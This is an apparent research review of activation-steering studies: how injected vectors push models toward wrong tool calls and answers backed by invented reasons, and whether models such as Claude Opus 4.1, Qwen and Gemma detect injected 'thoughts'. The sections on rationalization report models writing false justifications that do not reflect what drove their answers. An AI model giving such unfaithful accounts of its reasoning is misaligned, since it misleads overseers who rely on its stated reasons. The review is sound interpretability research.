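When the researchers subtracted the vector to discourage tool use, models rarely invented support for avoiding the tool. More often, they hesitated at length or changed direction. Qwen3-4B normally ran a search when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. With the vector subtracted, it questioned whether the tool also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details. The difference makes sense because a model only needs to find a doubt to avoid using a tool, whereas using one requires specific settings, which the model has to make up if the user hasn't given them.

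The replies in which the model dismisses an obstacle suggest that the injection changed its decision but left its reading of the prompt mostly intact. In the "Baby Shark" case, for example, the model described both the request and the tool correctly before choosing the wrong action. An unrelated vector, built from true and false answers to logic questions, changed none of the decisions, so general confusion is an unlikely cause.

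The written reasoning may also contribute to the effect. On When2Call, injection at the highest strength changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered directly. Once the model has written a false reason, the wrong action is a more natural conclusion. But the researchers also add the vector at more tokens when the reply is longer, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

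The judges knew which reply was steered, which may have made them more likely to see invented support in it. The study also doesn't report how often the models invent support when they wrongly use a tool without injection. When2Call labels the correct action for each request, so researchers could count such cases.

### When the reasons don't support the answer

Cox and colleagues found much less tidy rationalization. They steered five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters toward the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. To do this, they took the difference between the models' average activations before reasoning that ended in "yes" and before reasoning that ended in "no", and added it at every token after the prompt.

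A judge then checked whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the answer followed from it. In a random sample of 200 replies with steered wrong answers, the results were:

| Reasoning | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False statement that supports the answer | 47 | "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", so a sentence about him is plausible |
| True statements that don't support the answer | 40 | Limes are the cheapest fruit, so "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible |
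| Both faults | 108 | Muddled statements followed by an unsupported answer |
| Judged sound | 5 | Probably errors by the judge, since every answer was wrong |

Only about a quarter of the replies gave a false reason that, if true, would have justified the answer. The sample mixed different injection strengths, and replies with both faults became more common at higher strengths, so a sample from weaker injections might contain more successful rationalizations. The labels are also approximate, since 81.5% of the 200 replies got the same label when the same judge scored them again.

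The reply about limes suggests that the injection biased the model's answer rather than changed its input, because the model restated the relevant fact correctly and then contradicted it. Cox and colleagues argue from such cases that the injection can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the vector was still active when the model answered and may have pushed it directly to "yes" or "no". Stopping the injection just before the final answer would test this.

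The false statements are harder to attribute to a single cause. In a question about a golf tournament, a model correctly copied the fact that Mel finished above Ada, then added in the same sentence, "which means Ada finished above Mel". The injection may have disrupted the model's handling of the fact, or the model may have been working toward an answer that depended on the reversed order. Cox and colleagues point out that choosing a falsehood that supports the answer requires the ability to reason, so a general breakdown of that ability can't explain these cases.

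They also ran a test without steering, in which they replaced a model's correct reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer, then let the model finish. The model changed its answer in 10% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and task, so false reasons can produce a wrong answer without any injection. The multiplication example still lacks a control for the reverse effect, which would test whether a wrong answer can produce false reasons without injection.

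The type of question also matters, because a model that has to work through steps to reach an answer has less of an answer to justify at the start. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* identified a direction that represents how correct a model takes each answer choice to be. Steering with it made models invent reasoning for the chosen answer, but they reasoned in support of an already settled answer less often on multi-step mathematics problems. Cox and colleagues' results on logic puzzles point the same way, since the models' activations before any reasoning predicted the answer less well on these puzzles than on the other tasks.

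## Whether models notice an injected concept

A model sometimes objects to injected content it has just written. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* describes a user who asked Golden Gate Claude for an apple pie recipe without the bridge. After a few ordinary steps, the model wrote that "the iconic orange bridge will come into view" during baking, then added "Whoops, let me start over".

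Lindsey wondered whether a model that can recognise odd output can also detect what caused it. The pie recipe doesn't settle this, because the model could have noticed the bridge by reading its own text, as Llama 3.3 70B could when it restarted after a pasted digression. Researchers can show that a model detects the injection itself only if the model reports the injection before writing anything about the concept.

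### The injected-thought test

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He built vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, started each injection just before the question, and kept it running throughout the reply.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

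The 20% detection rate is a best case, since Lindsey picked the layer and strength that worked best. It also has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, because he tested only 50 words. The absence of false positives is more certain, because 0 in 100 trials would be unlikely if the true rate were much above 3%.

In this test, a model injected with the concept of oceans might claim to detect a thought about them just so it can mention oceans in its reply. To check, Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, so its claims don't seem to be just a way to mention the concept.

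The announcement in the prompt matters a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept. In one of those two, with "amphitheaters" injected, the model described concert halls "made of pure cognitive structure rather than stone and wood". Most studies in earlier sections made no such announcement, so their models may have had even less chance of reporting the injection.

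### How the concept enters the text unrecognised

Most trials failed even at the best settings. At low strengths, the model usually denied detecting anything and wrote an ordinary reply. Other failures contained the concept:

| Injected word | What Opus 4.1 wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | A denial, then "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" | It used the concept without reporting it |
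| Amphitheaters, in a later layer | A denial, then "my typical amphitheaters", then "wait, that's odd" | It reported the concept only after writing it |
| Dust, at high strength | "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" | It described the concept as something it could perceive |
| Vegetables, at high strength | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" | It lost its identity as an AI model |
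| Poetry, at high strength | "I find poetry as a living breath" | It didn't answer the question |

The ocean reply fits the injected concept in well because a calm ocean is a natural image for a mind in which nothing is wrong, so the word supports the model's denial. Using the concept fluently is therefore not evidence that the model recognized it as foreign. Lindsey allows that the model may have detected the injection internally, but that something else, such as a trained habit of refusing, kept it from saying so.

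"Amphitheaters" fits much less well. It supplies the noun that "my typical" needs, but the sentence makes no sense. The model then interrupted itself and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey doesn't count this as a success, since the word's appearance in the reply would be enough to prompt the correction.

In the "vegetables" reply, the model still writes grammatically, but as someone who benefits from eating vegetables. Golden Gate Claude similarly claimed to be a bridge. A model in this state would have trouble reporting an injection, because to do so it must still write as an AI model whose activations a researcher might change.

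### Detecting an injection without naming the concept

Lindsey's success rate combines the ability to report an injection with the ability to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in two large open models. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other nouns, and calculated the rates from coherent replies only. "Detected" means the model said yes.

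| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest naming rate | Yes answers without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a model had access to the content of the injection, its wrong guesses would be related to that content, such as "river" for "ocean".

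The fact that most wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grader counted related concepts as correct. A guess of "river" for "ocean" would probably have passed, so the guesses marked wrong were bound to be mostly unrelated. The low naming rates are better evidence, since the models rarely named even a related concept.

In another experiment, on Qwen only, the injection stopped at the end of the question, so the model wrote its reply without it. Detection hardly changed. Mentions of the injected concept fell sharply when the injection had been in layers 50 to 90, but not when it had been in layers 20 to 40.

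The drop suggests that models name the concept largely because the injection makes related words more likely. Almost any noun can follow "The injected thought is about", so if the vector for "bread" is still active, it can make "bread" the most likely noun without the model having recognised anything. The same could happen in a story or a list of pet names. If the concept was injected earlier, the stored activations of the question may carry enough of it to have the same effect. The vector has no such obvious connection to the word "yes".

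The timing of the guesses fits this account. With injection at layer 35, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and its correct ones about 43 words in. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model says "apple" by default unless the injection has time to push it towards something else.

Visible text can also make a model more likely to name the injected concept. Replacing the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word raised Qwen's naming rate at layer 35 from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. Without an injection, the visible word never led the models to report one, so they weren't simply reacting to an odd word in the conversation.

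*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post, tests 14 open models without requiring them to name the injected concept. The author asked each model whether it detected a thought about, say, oceans, while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". No model leaned significantly more towards yes when the concepts matched, so the yes answers didn't depend much on which concept was injected.

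Newer results complicate the idea that models name an injected concept only because the injection makes its name a more likely output. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than under steering alone (8.7%). With the same injection, Gemma 3 27B named the concept in 31.3% of trials when the question was about thoughts, compared with 3.3% under steering alone. Asking about a thought makes a noun a likely answer, which might explain part of that gap, but the question may also help Gemma retrieve the concept.

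### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

Researchers have traced the detection of injected concepts most closely in Gemma 3 27B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used transcoder features to find out what changed the model's answer.

Researchers found features in later layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Just after the injection layer, a very large number of other features, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which makes "no" less likely and lets the model say "yes".

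To test this, the researchers returned the top 200 gates to their normal activity while still injecting the concept. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead injected nothing but gave the gates their activity from injected runs, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

Changing the gates had much less effect on naming. To measure naming by itself, the researchers prefilled a reply claiming to detect a thought and let the model supply the concept. It named the right one 57.7% of the time when the gates were left alone and 46.2% when they were returned to normal. Naming improved when the researchers injected the concept in later layers, whereas detection was best with injections in the middle of the network.

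Detection does not ignore content completely, because information about the injected concept is available at the first stage of the circuit. Some evidence carriers are specific to a subject, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of topic in informal writing. But many different carriers suppress the same gates, so a suppressed gate gives little information about which concept was injected.

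A similar circuit in Opus 4.1 could explain the ocean reply. The injection may have been strong enough to make "ocean" likely but too weak to suppress the features that promote a denial. Nobody has published this analysis for Opus 4.1, so the explanation is a guess.

Training seems to create the ability to tell injected trials from normal ones. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injected concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released copies from several stages of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone didn't produce it.

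Training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. This supports Lindsey's suggestion that a habit of refusing can mask detection, so the rates from unmodified models probably understate what they can detect.

### Signals that disappear before the answer

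In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model detects an injected concept even though its answer, when asked, is almost always no. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed opening exchange, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model wrote nothing during the injection, so any effect had to come from the stored activations of that exchange.

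With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the researchers read the middle and late layers with the logit lens, they found that the injection made "yes" much more likely. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than they were without an injection.

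With the right prompt, the signal can show up in the model's answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document that explained how a model can use its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The document raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% when a concept had been injected, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% when there was no injection.

Such a document affects models differently. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen did about as well with a correct description of the intervention as with a prompt that falsely said the researchers had retrained its weights, which suggests that it can't tell what kind of change they made.

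The stored activations also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from the late layers. With the best prompt, it picked the injected concept 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Because the model answered with a number, a simple pull towards the concept's name can't explain its choices, but the injection could still have made that concept's entry on the list stand out. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a concept can persist in the activations without the model recognising it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

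### Whether injection just makes "yes" more likely

A model would appear to detect injections if the added vector made it more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Other researchers have since run similar controls on open models:

| Source | Models | Questions | Effect of injection |
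|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Unrelated questions | No more yes answers |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Unrelated questions | Under 3% yes, except on one question per model (22.7% and 11.2%) |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | False questions in the format of the injection test | 16% to 29% yes in two examples |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Plain facts | Probability of yes changed by under 0.2 points |
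| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Facts that people often get wrong | Probability of yes changed by up to 25.8 points |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | 14 open models | Plain facts | Score for yes rose about as much as on the injection question, on average |

The first and last rows can both be right, because Lindsey counted answers while the post compared the scores behind them. In an invented example, "yes" starts 12 points behind "no" when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, and 5 points behind when it is asked whether there is an injected thought. If injection adds 6 points to "yes" in both cases, the probability of "yes" rises to only 0.25% on the first question but to 73% on the second. Counting answers would show a large effect on the injection question and none on the control, even though the score for "yes" rose by the same amount on both.

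Lindsey's control therefore rules out a bias strong enough to overturn confident answers, but not a weaker one. A better control would use questions that the model initially answers with about the same confidence as the injection question. The post doesn't settle the matter for Claude either, because it covers only open models and their results vary widely. Some moved much further towards yes on the injection question than on plain facts, others did the opposite, and the average difference was close to zero.

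One explanation in the post is that injection makes models less certain, which moves confident answers towards the middle. On questions that a model normally answers with yes, such as whether the Earth is round, injection often pushed the scores towards no, which a general preference for "yes" can't explain.

Lederman and Mahowald's false questions come closer to a fair control because they copy the format of the injection test. Under injection, Qwen3-235B answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel its hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald consider most reliable, it answered yes to the real question more often than to any of the false ones. A bias towards yes in this kind of conversation probably explains part of the detection rate, but it doesn't explain all of it.

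They also asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no evidence. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did for itself. At some early layers it said yes much less often, and in an earlier version of their paper they took that gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that a longer question about Qwen itself also produced few yes answers. The length of the prompt, rather than its subject, seemed to explain much of the gap.

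Macar and colleagues tested whether detected concepts all point in a direction that makes the model more likely to say "yes". If they did, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects, they injected the difference between the two vectors and then its opposite. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. This counts against a single "yes" direction, but not against the idea that disturbances in general make the model less certain, since a vector and its opposite could both do that.

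Random vectors are a better test of whether uncertainty explains the "yes" answers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, random noise of the same size as a concept vector barely changed the probability of "yes", and Qwen3-VL-8B reported only 9% of random injections compared with 61% of concepts. But a random vector may disturb later layers less than a concept vector of the same size, so uncertainty could still contribute. Macar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Victor Godet in which a model detected injections better than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer, which a bias toward "yes" or "no" can't explain.

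### Whether the model can tell an injection from a strange prompt

Even if a model can detect injections, it might only be detecting that something is unusual. Lindsey's test can't separate these possibilities because its only unusual trials are those with an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

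When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labeled manipulative prompts as injections. This is weak evidence of confusion, since the models couldn't report a manipulative prompt and an injected thought was the nearest available answer. With that option added, Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish manipulative prompts from injected thoughts, although it had largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the simpler test.

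Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the simpler test doesn't establish that a model monitors its own activations. They couldn't test the Claude models because outsiders can't inject concepts into them. Claude models can name an injected word while copying the sentence they were reading, so they distinguish the two to some extent. But Lindsey didn't ask them to tell an injected concept from one that the prompt had steered them toward.
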